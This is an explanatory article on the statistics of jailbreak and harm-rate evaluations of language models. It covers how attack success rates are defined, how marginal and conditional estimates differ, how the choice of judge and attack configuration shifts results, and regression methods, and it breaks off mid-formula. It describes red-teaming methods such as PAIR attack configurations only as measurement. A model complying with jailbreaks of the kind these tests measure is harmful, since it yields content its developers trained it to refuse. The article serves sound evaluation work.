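# Marginal and conditional estimates of jailbreak and harm rates in AI systems

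## What does a jailbreak or harm rate average over?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Developers, academics and government institutes test for jailbreaks by sending a model many harmful requests and counting how often it complies. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). When the test uses plain risky requests with no attack, the percentage has names such as harm rate or violation rate.

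A jailbreak or harm rate is an average, and it is often unclear what it averages over. Twenty responses may come from twenty different requests or from five requests tried four times each, and the two sets do not provide the same information. Medical statisticians have long worked with grouped data like this, because patients are grouped within hospitals and measurements within patients. They distinguish a marginal estimate, which averages over the groups, from a conditional estimate, which holds the group fixed.

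### How an evaluation produces a rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a jailbreak test into its parts. The evaluator starts with a set of harmful goals, each written as a plain request. A jailbreak method turns each request into one or more altered prompts. The model under test, run with particular settings, returns a response, and a judge (a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model) labels the response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. If a goal has several responses, the evaluator also needs a rule for combining their labels into one verdict.

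That rule is easy to overlook because the name "attack success rate" (ASR) suggests a share of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an ASR normally counts goals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common version, in which a goal counts as a success if any one of its responses passes the judge. Other studies report the share of all responses that were harmful, so a reader who sees "ASR 60%" has to check whether it means 60% of goals or 60% of responses.

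Every part of the process, including the choice of goals, can make a whole group of responses more or less likely to be harmful. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, complied fully in 5.9% of its responses, but its compliance rate was 45.9% on the 112 requests that touched on copyright. If both figures are based on the same labels, those 112 requests account for nearly all of the compliance, and few requests in the set have a compliance rate near 5.9%.

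Repeated sampling also adds variation. In Larsen's data, 5% to 12% of requests changed label across the five seeds at temperature zero, depending on the model, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. Part of the change at temperature zero came from the judge rather than the model.

The rate also averages over the attack, which is usually a family of variants rather than one fixed procedure. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran an automated attack called PAIR against the small model Mistral-7B in nine configurations, using the same 100 requests each time. The average configuration succeeded on 39.7% of requests and the best on 69%, while at least one configuration succeeded on 88%. For a second attack family with 36 configurations, the corresponding figures on the same model were 15.9%, 81% and 100%. The second family averaged only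 2.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, so a rate pooled over models would depend heavily on which models were included.

The choice of judge can affect the rate more than any of this. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack on 150 cases (50 requests, three models). A judge that looks only for the absence of refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model applying a published scoring rubric gave 2.7%. The lower figure looks closer to the truth here, because 31 of 50 reviewed responses from one of the models merely restated the request. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much judges contribute to the variance of an estimated safety score, using 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. Differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the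 variance, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Because Messing treats a prompt and its response as a single unit, this breakdown cannot separate hard prompts from weak models.

A cluster is a group of responses that tend to come out alike because they share a prompt, an attack, a model or a judge.

### Five prompts, four responses each

For now, hold the attack, the model and the judge fixed, so that prompts are the only clusters. Write Y_ij for the label of response j to prompt i: 1 if harmful, 0 if not. Write p_i for the chance that a single response to prompt i is harmful. An invented evaluation might look like this:

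| Prompt i | p_i | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

In a real evaluation, the evaluator sees only the labels, not p_i, and estimates p_i from the last column. Larsen's "per-prompt compliance rate" is this kind of estimate, based on 20 responses.

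Eight of the 20 responses are harmful, which is 40%. Now pick one of the five prompts at random, without looking at which, and draw a response. The chance that it is harmful is 0.40. Suppose it is. Then the prompt is probably number 4 or 5, and the chance that a second response to the same prompt is harmful has gone up to 0.77 (the average of p_i², which is 0.305, divided by the average of p_i). This is what it means for responses to one prompt to be correlated. The covariance between two of them equals the variance of p_i across prompts:

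Cov(Y_ij, Y_ik) = Var(p_i), for two different responses j and k.

If all prompts were equally easy to break, the right-hand side would be zero and the correlation would vanish. (Its usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which governs how uncertain the 40% is.)

If we do the same thing knowing that the prompt is number 3, the chance that the next response is harmful stays at 0.25 even after one harmful response, because the model draws each response afresh. The responses are therefore independent given p_i but correlated in the pool, and all of that correlation comes from not knowing which prompt was used.

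Independence between attempts given p_i is still an assumption. It fails when an attack revises each attempt based on the last refusal, because each response then depends on the previous one. p_i is also specific to a particular set-up. Larsen's compliance rates pool four temperatures, so each is already an average over temperature.

### Odds, link functions and random intercepts

The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.25 corresponds to odds of one to three.

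Suppose that a model gives harmful responses 40% of the time under some attack and 20% of the time without it. There are three common ways to state the effect:

- The risk difference is 0.40 − 0.20, or 20 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is 0.40/0.20 = 2.
- The odds ratio is (0.40/0.60)/(0.20/0.80) = 2.67.

For rare events, the risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* warns against treating the two as interchangeable when the event is more common than about 10%, because the odds ratio then generally exaggerates the relative difference in risk. Many jailbreak rates are well above 10%, so an odds ratio of 2.67 does not mean "2.67 times as likely".

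Analysts use odds anyway because of how regression works. A regression adds up effects along a straight line, and a straight line will eventually leave the range from 0 to 1 in which probabilities live. The usual remedy is to apply the straight line to a transformed probability. The transformation is the link function, g:

g(p) = α + βx,

where x is, say, 1 with the attack and 0 without it. The choice of g settles what β measures, as *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* sets out. With the identity link, g(p) = p, β is a risk difference. With the log link it is the logarithm of a risk ratio. With the logit link, g(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), it is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The logit is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes.

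This model still treats all prompts alike. To let them differ, the analyst gives each prompt its own shift on the link scale, a random intercept u_i:

logit Pr(Y_ij = 1 | x_ij, u_i) = α + βx_ij + u_i, with u_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

A large σ means prompts differ a lot in how easily they break. The five invented prompts have no attack term. Their α is −1.10, the log-odds of 0.25, and their shifts are −4.0, −2.2, 0, 2.2 and 4.0. Prompt 3, with a shift of zero, is the typical prompt.

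The five shifts average zero, but the five probabilities average 0.40, not 0.25, because equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. From prompt 3, a shift of 2.2 upwards adds 50 percentage points, while the same shift downwards subtracts only 21, because the probability changes less as it nears zero. UCSD Psychology's *Marginal vs Conditional Effects*, a teaching page, gives the general rule that averaging the predictions across groups is not the same as predicting for the average group.

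### Marginal and conditional

The clearest current definitions of marginal and conditional effects come from trials that randomise whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or schools. In *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask the people who run such trials to state their estimand, the exact quantity they mean to estimate, and to say whether it is marginal or cluster-specific. To calculate a marginal (or "population-averaged") effect, researchers pool the outcomes under each treatment across everybody, whatever their cluster, and then compare the two pooled figures. To calculate a cluster-specific (or "conditional" or "subject-specific") effect, they compare the treatments within each cluster and then average the comparisons.

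The order of the two steps can change the answer. In a made-up trial from the framework, with two equal-sized clusters, the treatment raises the event rate from 50% to 90% in one cluster and from 10% to 50% in the other. The risk difference is 40 points both within each cluster and overall, but the odds ratio is 9.0 within each cluster and 5.4 overall. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility.

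In a jailbreak test, the conditional odds ratio compares the odds of a harmful response to the same prompt with and without the attack. The marginal odds ratio compares the odds for a randomly drawn prompt under attack with the odds for another randomly drawn prompt without it. *Comparing RE and PA models*, Sribney's help page for the statistics package Stata, explains the same contrast with employment and marriage. One parameter measures how marriage changes a given person's odds of employment, and the other compares the average married person with the average unmarried one. They remain different parameters even with unlimited data.

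When there is only a rate and no comparison, the marginal rate is the average of p_i over prompts, and a conditional rate is p_i for a stated prompt or a stated value of u_i. The average also needs weights. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes averages that count every participant equally from averages that count every cluster equally. With four responses to every prompt, counting responses equally and counting prompts equally give the same average. If an evaluator samples more responses from some prompts than from others, the pooled share of harmful responses gives more weight to those prompts.

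"Conditional" can mean "given the cluster", as above, or "given a covariate", a measured characteristic included in the regression, and the two meanings are often confused. Both kinds of conditioning change an odds ratio. *Making apples from oranges* notes that even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, the odds ratio changes when the analyst adds a baseline covariate that predicts the outcome. A single analysis can be conditional in both senses. *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 20 maternity units whose odds ratio is conditional on both the unit and seven covariates. In a safety evaluation, a regression that includes the category of harm but no prompt intercept gives an odds ratio that is conditional on the category and marginal over the prompts within it, so the label "adjusted" or "conditional" alone is incomplete.

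Clusters can also cross, as when every prompt goes to every model. The analyst can then hold the prompt fixed and average over models, which shows how exposed models in general are to one request, or hold the model fixed and average over prompts, as most published safety rates do. So anyone who calls a rate "marginal" needs to specify what it is averaged over.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees reword scripted statements about suicide risk, send them to one open model and mark whether each of the 829 responses did such things as invite further conversation. The design is crossed, and the regression has one random intercept for the statement and another for the participant. Judd and colleagues want the expected outcome for any response, not for a particular statement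 or participant, though they note that the same regression could also give conditional averages. They compute "population average estimates" by excluding the random effects. If that means setting both random intercepts to zero, the result is the rate for a typical statement and a typical participant, which on the logit scale is not the population average.

### Three quantities, one name

At least three different numbers can therefore appear in print as "the rate". For the five invented prompts they come out as follows:

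| Quantity | In symbols | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the prompt-level probabilities | average of p_i | 0.40 |
| Typical-prompt rate | p_i where u_i = 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of prompts broken at least once in four tries | average of 1 − (1 − p_i)⁴ | 0.57 expected, 3 of 5 observed |

Each of these numbers is valid, but comparing one kind with another can be misleading. In a 2023 paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival. They used the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each goal for their own method, but only one response per goal for the rival.

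The mean does not determine the other quantities either. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 models repeatedly on 100 harmful requests while varying the temperature and other sampling settings. The mean single-response rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the individual p_i changed a lot. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others rose from zero to a small positive value. The share of requests broken at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, though the mean had barely changed. Some evaluators report two of the numbers together for this or a similar reason. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives each model's mean safety score and the fraction of prompts with no observed failure.

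Mean performance can be estimated for the fixed set of questions in a benchmark or for the wider population of similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction in *New Report*, an announcement of its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics. The two point estimates are often close, but the second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a sample of that population.

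Current studies also choose different estimands for comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits a random intercept for each prompt, so the odds ratios it reports are conditional on the prompt. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a marginal logistic regression, on the grounds that its 20 items are too few to estimate reliably how much items vary. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting odds ratios measure different things and cannot be compared directly. The quantity an evaluator should report may well be different for a developer trying to fix one prompt and for a regulator estimating harm across millions of conversations.

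## When do marginal and conditional effects differ?

Marginal and conditional effects differ when prompts vary in how readily they elicit harmful responses and the link function is nonlinear. The size of the difference depends on the link function, how much the prompts vary, and how common harmful responses are.

The model is the random-intercept regression from the previous section, with any link g:

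g(p_i) = α + βx + u_i,

where x again marks the attack and the normally distributed shifts u_i have standard deviation σ. The conditional effect is β. To get the marginal effect, average p_i over all prompts with the attack and again without it, apply g to each average, and subtract.

### Four link functions

| Link | Conditional slope | Marginal slope | Marginal intercept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
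| Identity | β | β | α |
| Log | β | β | α + σ²/2 |
| Probit | β | β/√(1 + σ²) | α/√(1 + σ²) |
| Logit | β | about β/√(1 + 0.346σ²) | about α/√(1 + 0.346σ²) |

With the identity link, the model is p_i = α + βx + u_i. The shifts u_i average zero, so the mean rate is α + βx, and β is both the marginal and the conditional effect. Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern (2016) point out in *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* that the shifts need to have mean zero but don't need to be normally distributed. Even when the identity link is the wrong model, the marginal risk difference is still the mean of the prompts' individual risk differences. This holds, for example, if the attack raises some prompts' rates by 2 points and others' by 30.

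With the log link, p_i = exp(α + βx) · exp(u_i). The second factor does not involve x, so it comes out of the average as a constant. For normal shifts that constant is exp(σ²/2):

mean rate = exp(α + βx + σ²/2).

With a log link, the slope is still β, so the risk ratio is the same for one prompt as for the pool, but the rates differ. If the shifts are normal, the mean rate is exp(σ²/2) times the typical-prompt rate, or 7.4 times when σ = 2. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a prompt with a shift of +2 gains more than a prompt with a shift of −2 loses. Gory and colleagues add that the constant exists only if very large shifts are rare enough. With a heavy-tailed t-distribution, the average is infinite. A probability cannot be infinite, and even normal shifts can give values of p_i above 1, so the log link is only an approximation for rare events.

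The probit link is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so p_i = Φ(α + βx + u_i). To average this, imagine that each response has a hidden score, α + βx + u_i + ε, and is harmful when the score is above zero. The noise ε is standard normal and fresh for each response. For a given prompt, only ε varies, with variance 1. For a randomly drawn prompt, u_i varies as well, and the sum of two independent normal variables is normal with variance 1 + σ². Dividing the score by its standard deviation gives

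mean rate = Φ((α + βx)/√(1 + σ²)).

This is again a probit model, with every coefficient shrunk by the same factor. The result is exact. *Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference* (Heagerty and Zeger, 2000) gives a more general form that allows the spread to depend on x.

For the logit link, the noise ε follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. A logistic variable plus a normal one is neither logistic nor normal, so there is no exact formula. But the logistic curve lies close to a stretched normal curve: the probability at log-odds η is roughly Φ(cη), with c = 16√3/(15π), or about 0.588. Putting that into the probit result and converting back gives

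marginal slope ≈ β/√(1 + c²σ²), with c² ≈ 0.346.

Zeger, Liang and Albert published this approximation in 1988. Karlson and Jann quote it in *Marginal Odds Ratios* (2023) with the constant rounded to 0.35. Gory and colleagues credit *A Comparison of Cluster-Specific and Population-Averaged Approaches for Analyzing Correlated Binary Data* (Neuhaus, Kalbfleisch and Hauck, 1991) with work on similar attenuation factors. "Attenuation" here means that the marginal log odds ratio is closer to zero than the conditional one, so the marginal odds ratio is closer to 1.

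The intercept shrinks towards zero too, which pulls the mean rate towards 50%. The mean is therefore higher than the rate for a typical prompt when most prompts rarely cause a jailbreak, and lower when most prompts usually do.

Stata Press' *Dichotomous or binary responses*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the logit case with a plot of many S-shaped curves, one per person, that are equally steep but rise at different places. Their average rises over a wider range, from where the first curve starts rising to where the last one levels off, so it is flatter than any of them.

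The shrinkage is slight when σ is small. By the formula, the marginal log odds ratio is 96% of the conditional one at σ = 0.5, 86% at σ = 1, 65% at σ = 2 and 39% at σ = 4. In Sribney's example of five people whose shifts range only from −0.2 to 0.2, the conditional odds ratio is 1.822 and the marginal one is 1.817. Stata Press analyses a trial of two drugs for toenail infection, with 294 patients seen up to seven times each and an estimated σ of about 4.0. On one of the drugs, the odds of a badly detached nail are multiplied each month by 0.68 for a given patient and by 0.84 for the patients as a group. The formula predicts 0.86 for the group from the conditional figure, which is fairly close for such a large σ.

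Averaging a logistic model over normally distributed shifts does not give an exactly logistic curve. It would if the shifts followed a "bridge distribution" (Gory and colleagues, citing Wang and Louis), for which the shrinkage factor is constant. So if an analyst models the log-odds as a straight line in a numerical variable, such as prompt length, the marginal model and the conditional model with normal shifts cannot both be exactly right. A single yes-or-no variable, such as "attack or no attack", creates no conflict, because a marginal model with two free parameters can match any two rates.

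The formulas also need a value for σ, and an evaluation with one response per prompt provides almost no information about it, because each label is 1 with probability equal to the mean rate, however widely the p_i are spread. Gory and colleagues discuss a proof by Kim and Kim that an analyst can sometimes recover σ from such data anyway, because in the usual logistic model σ changes the shape of the averaged curve. They call this a paradox. The resulting estimate depends entirely on having the right link and the right distribution of shifts, so I would not use it to convert an odds ratio.

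### An attack that adds 1 to the logit

In a logit model with α = −4, σ = 2 and β = 1, 95% of prompts have harm probabilities between about 0.04% and 48% without the attack. Stata Press describes another way to express σ, the median odds ratio, which is the median ratio of the larger odds to the smaller across random pairs of prompts. For σ = 2 it is 6.7. The attack multiplies the odds by e, or 2.72, so swapping one prompt for another usually changes the odds more than adding the attack does.

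For the typical prompt, with u_i = 0, the rate rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. This is also the median prompt, with half of all prompts having lower rates, because a larger shift always means a larger probability. Computing the mean rates requires numerical integration over the distribution of shifts.

| | Without attack | With attack | Difference | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical prompt | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 2.72 |
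| Mean over prompts | 6.8% | 13.0% | 6.2 points | 2.05 |

Both rows describe the same attack on the same prompts, but the attack's effect in the second row is smaller when measured as an odds ratio and more than twice as large in percentage points.

The mean is so far above the median because a minority of prompts produces most of the harmful responses. Only about a quarter of prompts have a rate above 6.8% without the attack. The 2.3% of prompts that elicit a harmful response more than half the time account for about 22% of all harmful responses.

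Analysts sometimes report the first row as if it were the second, by setting the random intercept to zero and calling the result a population average. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, measured the resulting error in a simulation. They repeatedly sampled 1,000 patients from 20 medical centres, fitted a logistic model with a random intercept for each centre, and predicted risks for patients in 80 other centres. In their most clustered setting, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.2, predictions with the intercept set to zero were too low on average and too spread out, with a calibration slope of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over the fitted distribution of intercepts raised the slope to 0.98. The prompts in the running example vary much more than those centres did.

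### Why the approximation gives 1.91

For σ = 2, the attenuation formula divides β by 1.54, which gives a log odds ratio of 0.65 and an odds ratio of 1.91, compared with the correct value of 2.05. The formula's estimates of the two mean rates, 7.0% and 12.5%, are fairly close, but the first is slightly too high and the second slightly too low, and both errors lower the odds ratio.

An exact result for small effects shows where the error comes from. Suppose that an attack raises every prompt's logit by a tiny amount δ. Each p_i then rises by δ · p_i(1 − p_i), and the mean rate m rises by δ times the average of p_i(1 − p_i). To convert that rise to log-odds, divide by m(1 − m). The average of p_i(1 − p_i) equals m(1 − m) − Var(p_i), so

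marginal effect = δ(1 − ρ), with ρ = Var(p_i)/[m(1 − m)].

Var(p_i) is the covariance between the labels of two responses to the same prompt, and m(1 − m) is the variance of one label, so their ratio ρ is the intraclass correlation of the labels. Pooling the prompts shrinks a tiny effect by exactly the fraction ρ.

Now ρ depends on the baseline rate as well as on σ. In the running example, ρ is 0.25 without the attack and 0.31 with it, so the marginal effect is between 69% and 75% of the conditional one. Over the whole step from x = 0 to x = 1, it is 72%, which gives the 2.05. If the typical prompt had a 50% jailbreak rate and σ were the same, ρ would be 0.39, and the marginal effect would be only 61% of a small conditional effect.

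The approximation uses the same figure, 65%, at every rate, so it shrinks the effect too much when rates are far from 50% and too little when they are close to it. An attack that moves the typical prompt's log-odds from −0.5 to 0.5, again with σ = 2, has a marginal odds ratio of 1.83, but the formula still gives 1.91. The factor is constant in the probit model, but the logistic curve resembles the normal one only in the middle. In the tails, the normal curve drops towards zero much faster.

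The formula is good enough for a quick conversion between published figures. An analyst who has the fitted model should integrate instead, since that takes a fraction of a second.

### Rare harms

When events are rare, the odds nearly equal the probability, so the logit is nearly the log of the probability and the log-link results apply. The marginal and conditional odds ratios are then nearly equal, but the mean rate approaches exp(σ²/2) times the typical-prompt rate. In the next table, β = 1 and σ = 2 throughout, and only the intercept changes.

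| α | Typical-prompt rate | Mean rate | Mean divided by typical | Marginal odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 37.8% | 42.5% | 1.1 | 1.83 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 3.8 | 2.05 |
| −8 | 0.034% | 0.23% | 6.9 | 2.55 |
| Limit for very rare harm | – | – | 7.4 | 2.72 |

An evaluator who compares the two odds ratios in the third row, 2.55 and 2.72, could easily conclude that the distinction hardly matters for rare harms. For comparing attacks that is about right. For the rate itself it is badly wrong. In a million requests like those in the third row, the typical-prompt rate predicts about 340 harmful responses and the mean rate about 2,300. (In percentage points the gap is small, because both rates are.)

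The log-link rule is accurate for a logit model only if even the most breakable prompts rarely break, because those prompts produce most of the harm. The typical prompt in the running example breaks only 1.8% of the time, but the rule predicts a mean of 13.5% when the true mean is 6.8%. Under a log link with normal shifts, the prompts behind the harmful responses have shifts centred on σ² rather than on zero. With σ = 2 and α = −4, their centre is at a log-odds of 0, or a probability of one half, where the logit and the log differ greatly. With α = −8, the centre is at a log-odds of −4, and the rule works tolerably, predicting 0.25% against a true 0.23%.

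According to Stata Press, which cites Lin, Psaty and Kronmal, marginal and conditional effects nearly agree for very rare outcomes in logistic models but not in probit models. The probit result follows from the exact probit formula, in which the shrinkage depends only on σ. With σ = 2, the marginal probit slope is 45% of the conditional one, however rare the harm. Logit and probit models usually fit data about equally well, so a modest evaluation is unlikely to show which of them describes the far tail.

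The mean rate of a rare harm also depends heavily on the assumption of normal shifts, because it comes from prompts several units above the typical one, and an evaluation may contain only a handful of these. Extrapolating the mean from a fitted σ is therefore a poor substitute for testing many prompts.

### Pooling without confounding

The two-cluster trial in the previous section shows the same gap without any statistical model, so the gap doesn't depend on the random-intercept model's normal distribution. The next table reuses the trial's rates but replaces the two clusters with equal numbers of hard and easy prompts. The evaluator runs every prompt equally often with and without the attack.

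| | Without attack | With attack | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard prompts | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Easy prompts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| All prompts | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The risk ratio differs between the two kinds of prompt, and the pooled risk ratio lies between the two values, as an average would. The odds ratio is 9 for both kinds of prompt, but the pooled odds ratio is 5.4, so it cannot be a weighted average of the two.

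Karlson and Jann explain that marginal and conditional effects differ because the averaging happens on different scales. The attack's odds ratio is 9 if we average the log-odds of the two groups, but 5.4 if we average their probabilities and then convert the averages to odds.

There is no confounding here, because the same prompts were run with and without the attack. Both odds ratios are correct, since the attack multiplies the odds by 5.4 in the whole set and by 9 within each kind of prompt.

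Simpson's paradox looks similar and has a different cause. Suppose that an attack raises the rate on hard prompts from 10% to 20% and on easy prompts from 60% to 70%. The evaluator, though, tries the attack mostly on hard prompts (90% of attacked runs) and collects the baseline mostly on easy ones (90% of unattacked runs). The pooled rate is then 25% with the attack and 55% without it, so an attack that makes every prompt easier to break appears to make the model safer. Here the pooled comparison really is misleading about the attack, and the evaluator can repair it by running the same prompts in both conditions. The risk difference gives the problem away: it is +10 points for each kind of prompt and −30 points in the pool. Non-collapsibility of the odds ratio leaves the risk difference alone. (Some writers use "Simpson's paradox" for any association that changes on pooling, which blurs this.)

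A comparison can be unfair even when the pooled and within-group odds ratios agree. At the rates in the table, if half of the attacked runs are hard but just under 74% of the unattacked runs are, the pooled odds ratio is 9. This is the same as within each group, because the confounding happens to cancel the non-collapsibility. The pooled risk difference, however, is 49 points instead of 40.

Non-collapsibility also means the conditional odds ratio depends on which variables are conditioned on. In the running example, suppose harm category accounts for half of the variance in the prompts' shifts. The attack's odds ratio is 2.72 for a given prompt, about 2.37 over the prompts in a category of average difficulty, and 2.05 over all prompts. A regression that adjusts for category but not for prompt would give roughly the middle value. An analyst who adds predictors one at a time may see the attack's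 odds ratio rise only because the estimand has changed, and wrongly suspect that the earlier estimates were confounded.

Karlson and Jann take this as a reason to prefer the marginal odds ratio, since the conditional odds ratio changes with the variables the analyst includes and the marginal one does not. They also consider the marginal odds ratio easier to compare across studies and populations. This second advantage is limited in safety testing because the marginal odds ratio depends on the set of prompts. In the table on rare harms, it ranges from 1.83 to 2.55 while β and σ stay the same. Two benchmarks of different difficulty could therefore give different marginal odds ratios for an attack that multiplies every prompt's odds by the same factor.

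### When attenuation fails

The marginal odds ratio is closer to 1 than the conditional one when the attack shifts every prompt's logit equally, the shifts are independent of what gets attacked, and responses to the same prompt are positively correlated only because they share that prompt. Real evaluations can violate each condition.

Attacks do not work equally well on every prompt. A model with a random slope allows for this by giving prompt i an effect of β + v_i, where v_i has mean zero and its own variance. Prompt i's total shift is then u_i without the attack and u_i + v_i with it, so the variance of the shift across prompts changes with x, from S₀² without the attack to S₁² with it.

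With the identity link, the marginal effect is still β, the average effect. With the log link, the marginal slope becomes β + (S₁² − S₀²)/2, so even the marginal and conditional risk ratios no longer agree. With the probit link, the marginal slope is (α + β)/√(1 + S₁²) − α/√(1 + S₀²), which follows from Heagerty and Zeger's general result. They add that when the spread depends on a covariate, the marginal and conditional models have different functional forms, so no single shrinkage factor relates them. In *A note on marginalization of regression parameters from mixed models*, Hedeker, du Toit and colleagues (2018) use numerical integration to obtain the marginal coefficients for logistic models with several random effects.

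Suppose that, in the running example (α = −4, σ = 2), an attack has no effect on the typical prompt (β = 0) but raises the standard deviation of the shifts from 2 to 3. It makes half the prompts easier to break and the other half harder, perhaps because its wording triggers refusals. The typical-prompt rate stays at 1.8% and the average conditional log odds ratio is zero, but the mean rate rises from 6.8% to 12.6%. The marginal odds ratio is 1.98, almost the same as for the attack that added 1 to every logit. A developer who looked only at the fixed slope would dismiss this attack, even though it nearly doubles the number of harmful responses.

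Ignoring such a change in spread can also bias the conditional estimate. Heagerty and Zeger calculated the bias when an analyst assumes one σ for all clusters but the true σ differs between two types of cluster, with values from 0 to 3. The conditional log odds ratio comparing the two types was off by as much as about 80%, and the marginal one by no more than about 15%. The estimated effect of a variable that changed within clusters had little bias. In a jailbreak test, a comparison between harm categories would be open to the larger bias, since each prompt belongs to a single category. Comparing attack with no attack on the same prompts would be safer, so long as the spread does not depend on the attack. Heagerty and Zeger's motivating example was a study of rat litters, in which the variation among litters depended on whether the mothers had received a toxic substance.

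In *Deviations from the population-averaged versus cluster-specific relationship for clustered binary data*, Ten Have, Miller and colleagues (2004) collected medical datasets that depart from the expected attenuation and traced the departures to three causes.

The random-intercept model cannot produce negative correlation within clusters, because the covariance it implies, Var(p_i), is never negative. When labels are negatively correlated, the best fit sets σ to zero, which implies no attenuation. Jailbreak tests can create such labels by design. If the evaluator stops at the first success, each prompt has at most one harmful response, so a success on one attempt rules out success on any other attempt at that prompt.

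Marginal and conditional effects also differ when there is confounding by cluster, as in the Simpson example. When the attack is used disproportionately on certain prompts, the pooled odds ratio can be larger or smaller than the conditional one. Suppose the rates are those in the hard-and-easy table, and that 90% of attacked runs use easy prompts while 90% of unattacked runs use hard ones. The pooled odds ratio is then 38, compared with 9 within each kind of prompt. A random intercept does not remove this problem, because the model assumes that the shifts are independent of x. Pavlou and colleagues recommend adding each cluster's mean of x to the regression as a predictor. When the clusters are prompts, this mean is the share of a prompt's runs that used the attack. The problem does not arise if that share is the same for every prompt.

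The remaining cause is the use of earlier outcomes to predict later ones. An analyst of repeated attempts might include the previous label as a predictor to test whether one refusal makes the next more likely. But even the first label depends on the prompt's random intercept, so the predictor is correlated with that intercept, and refusals due to a hard prompt can look like an effect of past refusals.

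In all three situations, Ten Have and colleagues found that a standard random-intercept logistic model appeared to give biased estimates. They suggest fitting both kinds of model and comparing the results as a sensitivity analysis. If the marginal odds ratio is further from 1 than the conditional one, or the two agree even though the spread among prompts is large and the harm is common, the analyst should check how the evaluation assigned attacks to prompts and when it stopped sampling before interpreting either number.

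## How is each kind of estimate computed?

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful prompts to two models, A and B, and samples five responses from each model to every prompt. Model A gives 68 harmful responses out of 1,000, and model B gives 130. For 121 of the prompts, none of the ten responses is harmful, and no prompt gets ten harmful responses.

These invented counts are the averages that the previous section's running example (α = −4, β = 1, σ = 2) would produce with model B in place of the attack. The correct odds ratios between the models are therefore known in advance to be 2.72 for a given prompt and 2.05 over all prompts.

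### Plain averaging

The share of harmful responses is 6.8% for model A and 13.0% for model B. Both rates are marginal over prompts, and computing them requires no regression or assumption about how prompts vary. The standard error, however, must account for dependence between responses. For model A it is about 1.1 percentage points, but treating the 1,000 responses as independent would give 0.8.

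Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, argue against plain averaging when the goal is to find which of two groups of items has the higher average quality. They model an AI judge that accepts or rejects items, where each item has a quality on the log-odds scale. Comparing the groups' acceptance rates can give the wrong answer, and a larger sample does not help. For example, a group with log-odds of −4 and 0 has the same average quality as a group with −2 and −2, but the first group's acceptance rate is 26% and the second's is 12%. The bias exists only because Li and Ding's estimand is an average of log-odds. The plain average is correct for an evaluator who wants to know how often a model produces harm, because that rate is an average of probabilities.

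### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) extend plain averaging to a regression with several predictors. The analyst writes a model for the mean rate only, here logit(μ) = α + βx, and solves

Σ_i D_iᵀ V_i⁻¹ (Y_i − μ_i) = 0.

For prompt i, Y_i is the list of ten labels, μ_i is the list of their expected values, and D_i contains the derivatives of μ_i with respect to α and β. V_i is a working guess at the covariance of the labels:

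V_i = A_i^½ R A_i^½,

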